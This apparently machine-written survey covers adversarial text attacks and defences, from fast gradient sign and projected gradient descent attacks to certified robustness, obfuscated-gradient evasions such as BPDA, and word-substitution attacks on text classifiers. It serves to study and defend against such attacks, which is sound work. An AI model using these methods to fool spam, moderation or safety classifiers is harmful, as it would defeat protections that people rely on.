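# Certified and empirical defences against adversarial text attacks, from Goodfellow et al. to 2026

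## Adversarial text and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial text is text that someone has deliberately altered so that a language model gets it wrong, although a human reader would still give the original answer. The alteration can be a single word. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". The paper's classifier correctly labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, a term borrowed from image recognition.

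Adversarial text matters wherever someone profits from a model's wrong answer. Spammers want to get past filters, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* that sellers could alter reviews to make a recommendation system promote poor products.

Defences are classed as empirical or certified according to the evidence that they work. The only evidence for an empirical defence is its record against the attacks tried so far. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated set will alter the correct answer. The proof may be absolute or hold with a stated probability. Empirical defences are far more common. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that developers tend to adopt protections because they appear to work in practice, and warns that new attacks may undo them. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022),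 in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, instead sort text defences by method into adversarial training (training on altered inputs), detection or correction of the alterations, and certification. Most of the work they reviewed uses adversarial training.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Much of this research concerns text classifiers, programs that assign a text to one of several fixed categories. A neural classifier first replaces each word with a vector called a word embedding, often a few hundred numbers long. Training on large bodies of text gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The network combines the vectors, layer by layer, into one score per category, converts the scores into probabilities, and outputs the most probable category.

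Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct category. If a review is negative and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. The gradient is a list with one slope per weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. The program then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

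An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights fixed and the input free to move. The gradient with respect to the input shows which numbers in which word vectors would raise the loss fastest. Write e for the vector of one word, e′ for the vector of a possible replacement and L for the loss. Then

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇L(e)

so one gradient gives an estimate of the damage from every possible swap, without running the network on each altered text. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and exchanging one word for another is seldom a small change, so a careful attacker checks the best candidates on the model itself. The fast gradient sign method, an early and cheap attack on image classifiers, takes a single step along this gradient.

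Three collections of text recur in the experiments. IMDB, from Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. AG News, which Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) assembled for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, has 120,000 training and 7,600 test items in four topics. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, lists the topics as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

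### Perturbation sets and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness means little until it comes with a list of what the attacker may do. The perturbation set of an input x, written B(x), contains all the altered versions of x that the attacker is free to use. Jia and colleagues define it for word substitutions. Each word xᵢ has a set S(x, i) of permitted words, which includes xᵢ itself, and B(x) holds every text that takes one word from each of these sets:

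B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every position i }

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model f gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right on every member of the perturbation set. For n test inputs xⱼ with correct answers yⱼ,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σⱼ 1[ f(x′) = yⱼ for every x′ in B(xⱼ) ]

where 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero if it fails. A single bad version among millions makes the whole input count as wrong.

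Trying every version would measure this directly, but it works only for very short texts. If each word in a ten-word review can stay or be replaced by one of three synonyms, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 versions, which a classifier that handles a thousand texts a second can check in about 17 minutes. A twenty-word review has over a trillion versions, which would take the same classifier 35 years. Real reviews are longer still, and Jia and colleagues found that IMDB reviews had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions under their substitution rules, with a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

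Capping the number of edits greatly shrinks the set. If the attacker may change at most two of the ten words, 436 versions remain (the original, 30 with one change and 405 with two). But the set is still large for longer texts, and a 200-word review has about 600 billion versions with exactly five changes.

### Bounds from above and below

Since nobody can compute robust accuracy directly for texts of ordinary length, researchers trap it between two numbers that they can compute.

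The upper bound is accuracy under attack. A search program looks for a harmful version of each test input, and researchers count the inputs that the model still gets right. Every failure the search finds is real, but it may miss others, so true robust accuracy is at most this figure.

The lower one is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that nothing in the perturbation set changes the correct answer. Without extra knowledge of the model's structure, according to *SAFER* (2020), a work on certifying models against synonym attacks, such a proof would have to examine every candidate sentence. Practical methods find a way around this. Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and highest possible value for every unit of the network, and randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the text. The first of these in effect covers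 a region larger and simpler than the perturbation set. If the model is right everywhere in the region, it is right on every member of the set. If the proof fails, the model may be robust all the same, and the input simply goes uncounted. Provided that the attacker may also leave the text alone, the figures line up as

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

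Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the closer those two figures are, the more precisely it is known. Jia and colleagues trained one IMDB classifier so that its robustness could be certified. It kept 75.0% accuracy under their attack, and its certified accuracy was 74.2%, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. They trained a second classifier of the same design on extra copies of the reviews with randomly substituted words. Its accuracy under attack was 35.2% and its certified accuracy was 0.3%.

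For the second result, the true value could be almost anywhere below 35.2%. The attack may have been weak, in which case a more thorough search would lower the upper figure. Or the proof may have been loose, because the region it covered included combinations of numbers that no permitted text produces, and the model erred on some of those. Jia and colleagues left both possibilities open. A stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow such a gap, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Even a narrow gap applies to only one perturbation set. The 74.2% figure covers substitutions from particular word lists and gives no assurance about misspellings or added sentences.

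### How text differs from images

Researchers developed most of these ideas on images first, and the ideas do not transfer easily to text. An image is a grid of numbers, and a common perturbation set lets each pixel change by at most ε, an amount too small for a viewer to notice. Words cannot be changed by such small amounts. If an attacker moves the vector for "good" slightly along the gradient, the new vector does not correspond to any word, and moving to the nearest real word may undo the effect. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) distinguishes two difficulties: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and minimising that distance would require gradients with respect to a discrete input.

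Edits to text are also visible. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) notes that a spelling checker may catch a changed letter before the classifier receives it. For this reason, the usual requirement is that an edit should preserve the meaning, even if a reader can see it, according to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021).

Preserving meaning is harder to specify than "at most ε per pixel", because deleting the single word "not" can turn a complaint into praise, while altering a few pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Counting edits is little help because, as Wang and colleagues point out, two texts can have the same number of changed words even though one agrees with the original and the other contradicts it.

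Distance between word embeddings seems a better guide, but it can be small even for words with opposite meanings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) showed that "east" and "west", or "expensive" and "inexpensive", get very similar vectors because they occur in nearly the same contexts. Its remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors to move known synonyms together and known opposites apart. This requires ready-made lists of such pairs, a limitation that *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still gives as a reason to train a classifier to separate synonyms from opposites.

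Jia and colleagues drew each word's substitutes from its nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, using at most eight and filtering out those that made the sentence implausible. They also tested a shortcut that merges all neighbouring words into one class and gives the model a single vector for each class. Because small differences in meaning add up across chains of neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

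The choice of word lists therefore matters as much for a proof as for an attack. If the list of substitutes for "good" includes "bad", a model can be certified only if its output stays the same after that swap, even when the change in meaning should change the output.

Texts also vary in length. The second sentence of an SNLI pair averages 8.3 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while an IMDB review can run to hundreds of words, which gives an attacker many more places to make changes. A classifier has to convert all texts to a common size, for instance by averaging their word vectors. Zhang and colleagues, whose network takes single characters as input, fixed the input length at 1,014 characters and ignored any text beyond that.

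Because texts vary in length, attackers can also use insertions and deletions. Adding one word at the start of a review shifts every later word by one place, so a position-by-position comparison finds differences nearly everywhere. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and in this example it is only one. The certificates of Jia and colleagues cover only substitutions.

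### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much of the model the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which may be a score for each category or only the predicted category.

Scores are nearly as useful to an attacker as gradients. The attacker can delete words one at a time, find the one whose removal most lowers the correct category's score, and replace that word first. An attacker who sees only the model's answers gets no sign of progress until the answer changes, so some attacks start from an input the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it using gradients, and try the results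 on the real target, since adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another.

None of this affects a valid certificate, which covers every version in the perturbation set however the attacker found it. But it matters a great deal for an empirical defence, as does the attacker's knowledge of the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what the attacker may do. Suppose a developer puts a spelling corrector in front of a classifier. A test with random typos would overstate the defence's robustness, because an adaptive attacker can run the corrector privately and keep only the typos that it repairs wrongly. If the developer then improves the corrector,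 the evaluation has to start again with an attack on the new version.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring a defence by the most damaging attack on each input. If two attacks each break 30 texts out of 100, reporting them separately gives an accuracy of 70% for each. But if they break no text in common, an attacker who can use either one reduces the model's accuracy to 40%.

Even so, tests with adaptive attacks have often overestimated how robust a defence is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, mostly for image classifiers. Almost all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with well-known tools. One defence kept only the largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero, which made the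 model's predictions change abruptly and its gradients useless to an attacker. Where gradients failed, the team sometimes used attacks that need only the model's scores or final predictions. They attributed the flawed evaluations partly to researchers reusing attacks that had broken earlier defences without adapting them to the new ones. Their own attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack worked against every defence, and they concluded that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

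## 2013–2018: adversarial training in image recognition

### The first search for adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make an image classifier f give a wrong answer of their choosing. For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong category l, they wanted the change r that would

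minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of r. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network, so they minimised c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term keeps the change small and the second pulls the answer towards l. A general-purpose optimisation routine called L-BFGS did the minimising, and they repeated it with different values of c to find the smallest change that still worked.

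The search for misleading changes succeeded on every image tested. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, an average change of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to reduce a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise did far less harm. With a standard deviation of 1, it made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% right. The altered digits also fooled other networks. Those made against a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never did.

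Szegedy and colleagues then tried training on the altered digits with their correct labels. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data. Error on unaltered test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout (switching off random units during training). Accuracy improved only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the inner layers. The method was too slow for extensive experiments because every adversarial example needed its own optimisation run and became outdated as the network changed.

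### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search with a single formula. They derived it from their argument that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to the networks' extreme nonlinearity or to overfitting.

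Consider one unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, giving w · x. An attacker who adds a change η to the input gets

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose no single input may move by more than ε. The attacker does best by raising each input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering each input that has a negative weight by ε, which is written η = ε·sign(w). Every input then pushes the sum the same way. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by

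w · η = ε · m · n

The limit on the change to each input stays fixed, while the total effect grows with the number of inputs. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and n = 1,000, changing every input by 0.01 in the direction that increases the sum raises it by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have magnitude 0.1, randomly raising or lowering each input by 0.01 typically shifts the sum by only about 0.03.

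A deep network isn't linear overall, but its designers choose units that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore relied on the straight-line estimate described earlier for word swaps, by which a small change η raises the loss J by about η · ∇ₓJ. This has the same form as the single unit, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the most damaging change:

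η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ denotes the network's weights and y the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, which requires one gradient calculation per image. Text researchers began applying the same step to word embeddings in 2016.

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a simple one-layer classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a strong design at the time, to 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read the digits after a change of 0.25 because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper.

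For logistic regression, which has only one layer of weights, the straight-line assumption introduces no error. A model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered digits wrong. In this case one can also calculate the worst possible outcome. If the labels are y = +1 and y = −1 and b is a constant that the model adds to the sum, then the model is right on every permitted version of x exactly when

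y(w · x + b) > ε · ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. Checking this inequality amounts to a certificate. Deep networks have no such simple test, which is why certifying them took years of further work.

### The first practical adversarial training

With adversarial examples now cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues built them into the training loss:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α · J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

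Goodfellow et al. trained the network on a weighted sum of two losses, the first on the original image and the second on its altered version. They weighted the two equally (α = 0.5) and did not try other values. They recomputed the alterations at each step, so the network always trained on images that targeted its current weaknesses.

With adversarial training, the maxout network's error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. To check whether any change to the training images would have worked as well, the team trained other networks on images with added random noise of the same maximum size. They also tested an ensemble of twelve ordinary networks.

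| MNIST network | Error on adversarial digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Trained with every pixel moved by +ε or −ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Trained with random noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Twelve ordinary networks combined | 91.1% | not given |
| Adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Random noise barely helped, as the linear account predicts, because it rarely lines up with the gradient. After adversarial training, the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it misclassified an adversarial digit, so a system that rejected low-confidence answers would have missed many of the errors.

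Adversarial training reduced error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow et al. then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and began using error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Five runs gave an average error of 0.782%, against 1.14% for the larger network without adversarial training. This was the best published result on this version of MNIST, though statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. Goodfellow et al. valued adversarial training partly as a way to reduce overfitting, but later results for accuracy on harder unaltered images were less favourable.

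The 17.9% error rate also comes from the one-step attack that the network was trained against. The corresponding accuracy of 82.1% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Why training against one step fails

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and takes a single step to a corner of the permitted region. Training on the resulting image lowers the loss at that corner but does little to control it elsewhere. The network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image points towards a harmless corner. An iterated attack can follow this curvature because it takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

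Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when ε, the maximum change allowed to each pixel, was large, networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to the narrow range of alterations that the method produces and had no resistance to an iterated attack. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for one-step training to work reasonably well. They also showed that one-step tests can be misleading. An earlier work had reported 70% accuracy with ε = 0.7, but an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, leaving a classifier no way to identify the original.

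The failure can be sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network with the one-step method on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. Within one pass through the training data, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted the one-step attack. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches. Within one such interval, the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and the ten-step attack fell from 0.82, a close match, to 0.00, no alignment. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% in the same interval. The training attack had become harmless, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Even a three-step attack gave the wrong impression, since accuracy under it rose to 86% as accuracy under the ten-step attack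 collapsed.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues began from the result they wanted, a network with a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image. They wrote this as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E denotes the average over images and their labels, and S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximisation is the attacker's task of finding the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the defender's task of choosing weights that keep this worst loss low. The fast gradient sign method is a crude one-step attempt at the inner problem.

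For a better attempt they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point in the permitted region and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is a small step size, and Π is the projection that gives the method its name. If a step moves any pixel more than ε from its original value, Π brings that pixel back to the limit. The training program then updates the weights using the altered image instead of the original. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily in practice.

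Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) depends on how close PGD gets to the true maximum of the loss. The loss surface has many separate peaks, and an attack might stop at a low one. Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment is good evidence about typical peaks, but it can't rule out a rare higher one, as they acknowledged. Training with PGD therefore does not deliver the guarantee that the min-max objective describes, and the defence remains empirical.

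On MNIST, the network was trained with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) per image, and its accuracy on clean images was 98.8%. Accuracy fell to 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points. The longer search found errors that the attack used in training had missed.

CIFAR-10 was much harder than MNIST. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and training used seven PGD steps of size 2. The trained network was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, whereas on MNIST robustness had barely reduced clean accuracy. The seven steps also added seven gradient calculations for every batch of training images. The network had to be large, too, because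 small ones trained against PGD assigned every image to the same category.

### Hidden gradients

PGD and similar attacks soon became the standard test for a new defence, and many defences seemed to pass. An earlier defence, defensive distillation, had also withstood existing attacks until *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger ones and showed that distillation had only limited value.

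In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none came with a proof. Seven seemed strong because they obfuscated gradients, which means they kept the attacker from getting gradients useful for finding images that fool the model, even though such images still existed. The researchers identified three ways defences do this and found a way around each.

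Some defences shatter the gradient with a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. The attackers ran the defended network normally but substituted a smooth ramp for the rounding when computing the gradient, a technique they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The encoding's developers had reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 80% with it. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. PGD training without the encoding achieved more than 30%, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker.

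Other defences make the gradient random. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and its developers had considered it computationally impossible to attack the full range of random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

In the remaining cases, the calculation is so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. PixelDefend, which used a second network to clean up each image first, had a claimed accuracy of 46%. Its accuracy fell to 9% when the attackers approximated the gradient of the cleaning step.

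"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partially broke the seventh. The two other defences it tested both used adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their claims. On CIFAR-10, PGD training kept an accuracy of 47% under attack, while the second method kept 15%, even though the attack could change each pixel by only about half as much.

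Athalye and colleagues also listed checks that a developer can run for hidden gradients. A one-step attack should not beat an iterated one, and an attacker without access to the model should not do better than one with access. If the attacker can change the image without limit, accuracy should fall to zero. Thermometer encoding had failed the second check in its developers' own tests, where images made against a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger direct attack left it at 80%.

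A defence that passes every check can still fail against a new attack, and ruling that out requires showing that no attack will work. Provable defences were attractive because no later attack can lower a valid certified accuracy. Athalye and colleagues left two such defences from the same conference out of their study. However, provable defences made models less accurate, a problem that researchers also faced when they later adapted image certificates to text.

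### Image models in 2025–2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records the result of any tailored attack that lowers accuracy further. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, which allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, an ordinary network has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% under attack, less than two points below their original figure, so their result has held up well against years of stronger attacks.

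One model in the ranking was trained for provable robustness. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about half that of the Mądry model.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, which uses ten-step PGD and has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under attack. Much of the improvement since 2017 comes from scale. The team trained on 300 million computer-generated images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Progress has been slower on datasets with more categories. The best RobustBench model for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66%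 accuracy under attack.

The ranking has changed little since. Its newest model dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of identical design. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100.

Hidden gradients also remain a problem. MeanSparse, an addition to the leading model that suppresses small variations inside the network, seemed to raise its accuracy under attack to 75.28%. An attack using BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, below the model's accuracy without the addition. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a similar gain from replacing the last stage of the leading model with one that compares each image with typical members of each category. Accuracy under attack rose from 74.1% to 76.4% in Wang's tests, while clean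 accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledges that the new stage obscures gradients and designed special attacks to compensate. Given the MeanSparse result, the gain is provisional until other researchers have attacked the model.

One-step adversarial training has become usable again. Pan keeps a running average of the network's weights, which stays robust when the current weights suddenly fail, and resets the network to that average when accuracy under a ten-step attack drops. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented these failures in every run and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it slightly outperformed a multi-step method with about half the computation.

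More computation alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. In a small trial, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the leading model, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. A limit of 8/255 per pixel therefore still allows some changes that alter the correct answer, as a poorly chosen synonym list does for text.

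## 2016–2020: adversarial training on word embeddings

Words, unlike pixels, cannot change by small amounts. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) therefore makes small changes to the word embeddings instead. This method usually made classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, but did much less to protect them from attackers who change the words themselves.

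### Moving the vectors

Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory of what it has read. They first trained it to predict the next word in a text and then to classify whole texts. Let s be all of a text's word vectors joined into one long vector, y the correct category and θ̂ the network's current weights. The perturbation r is

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ̂)

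The gradient g points in the direction in which the correct answer's probability rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the vectors the opposite way and raises the loss. Dividing g by its length ‖g‖₂ leaves only its direction, and ε sets how far the vectors move. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by the same amount. This formula instead gives the whole text one budget and spends most of it on the words that affect the answer most. Training then minimises the usual loss plus the average loss on the moved vectors:

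L_adv = −(1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | sₙ + rₙ; θ)

The word vectors are themselves adjustable during training, which leaves the network an easy way out. It could make every vector 100 times longer and the weights that read them 100 times smaller. Its answers would stay the same, but a shift of length ε would have only a hundredth of the effect. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalised the vector vₖ of each word k:

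v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v)

The mean E(v) and variance Var(v) are taken over the whole vocabulary and weighted by each word's frequency in the training texts. Each normalised coordinate has a variance of 1, so a typical IMDB vector, with 256 coordinates, has a length of √256 = 16. Setting ε = 5 worked well. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, moves each vector by 5/√239 ≈ 0.3, or about 2% of its length.

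### The virtual variant

Adversarial training needs the correct label y to know which way to push. Virtual adversarial training drops this requirement by penalising any change in the model's output probabilities:

KL[ p(· | s; θ̂) ‖ p(· | s + r; θ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far the probabilities q are from the probabilities p, and is zero when they agree. If a perturbation lowers a model's probability for "positive" from 90% to 60%, the divergence is about 0.23. The penalty compares the model's predictions with and without the perturbation, so it also works on unlabelled reviews. The method is called "virtual" because the model's current prediction stands in for the missing label.

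The divergence is at its minimum when r is zero, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction for finding the most harmful r. The solution, set out in full in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), is to make a tiny random shift, compute the gradient at that point and rescale it to length ε. Repeating the step gives a better estimate, but one round was enough in the paper's experiments. Training takes at most three times as much computation as usual.

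### Lower error on unaltered reviews

Virtual adversarial training can use the 50,000 unlabelled reviews in IMDB. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later repeated the experiments with their own code and got similar results (*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, 2018).

| Training method | Reviews used | Original test error | Error in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | labelled | 7.39% | 7.05% |
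| Random noise | labelled | 7.20% | 6.74% |
| Random noise | labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% | 6.44% |
| Adversarial | labelled | 6.21% | 6.12% |
| Virtual adversarial | labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% | 5.69% |

In the original experiment, the model with virtual adversarial training misclassified about 370 fewer of the 25,000 test reviews than the baseline. Some of this gain came from the unlabelled reviews, since training with random noise also improved when they were added. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review snippets, adversarial training cut the error from 17.9% to 16.8%, but the virtual variant, which also used unlabelled text, raised it to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on unlabelled text had outweighed the loss on the few labelled snippets.

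All these figures are error rates on clean text. Miyato and colleagues did not attack their models. They proposed the method only as a regulariser, to reduce overfitting, and wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed word vector does not correspond to any word and an attacker presumably cannot access the embedding layer.

Training did improve the vectors in one respect, by separating "good" from "bad". In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", but it fell to 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training. Counter-fitting also separates opposites, but it needs lists of them, whereas here the review labels were enough.

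### Why the moved vectors match no word

Word embeddings are isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the gradient can point in any direction in that space. A perturbed embedding therefore almost never lands on another word, and the perturbation rarely even points towards one. Sato and colleagues looked for the word that best matched the direction of each perturbation. For "practise", in a sentence by a learner of English, the best match was the misspelling "UNFORTUNETELY".

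The perturbations are also too short to reach most real substitutes. Miyato and colleagues measured cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. After either kind of adversarial training, the nearest neighbour of "great" was at a cosine distance of 0.159. For two vectors of length 16, that corresponds to a straight-line distance of

16 · √(2 × 0.159) ≈ 9

With ε = 5, training covers a total shift of at most 5 across the entire review, and replacing "great" with its nearest neighbour causes a much larger shift. This estimate is rough because vector lengths vary, but it shows why good results inside the training region are weak evidence of robustness to real substitutions. A model may still resist some substitutions, but the training doesn't ensure that it will.

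Raising ε until the ball holds all of a word's synonyms also brings in many other points, possibly including words with the opposite meaning. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) projected word vectors onto a plane and found that the region spanned by a word's substitutes had, on average, only 8.4% of the area of the smallest circle around them. Some defences therefore train inside the spanned region. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), for example, samples points from it.

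Sato and colleagues kept the perturbations small but built each one from the directions to the ten nearest words. The IMDB error was 6.08%, almost the same as the 6.12% for unrestricted adversarial training. Because the perturbations now pointed towards real words, they could read the largest one as a word swap and try it on a classifier. In one review, changing "this" to "that" turned the prediction from negative to positive. Another perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse", a swap that could also change the correct label. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, also steered vectors towards nearby words, and discarded the smallest shifts so that only a few words changed.

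### FreeLB

By 2019 most researchers built text classifiers by fine-tuning a large network such as BERT or RoBERTa instead of training one from scratch. These networks had already been trained on huge amounts of text, and fine-tuning trained them further on the task at hand. A network with hundreds of millions of weights easily overfits a few thousand examples, so a good regulariser was valuable. The usual test was GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks.

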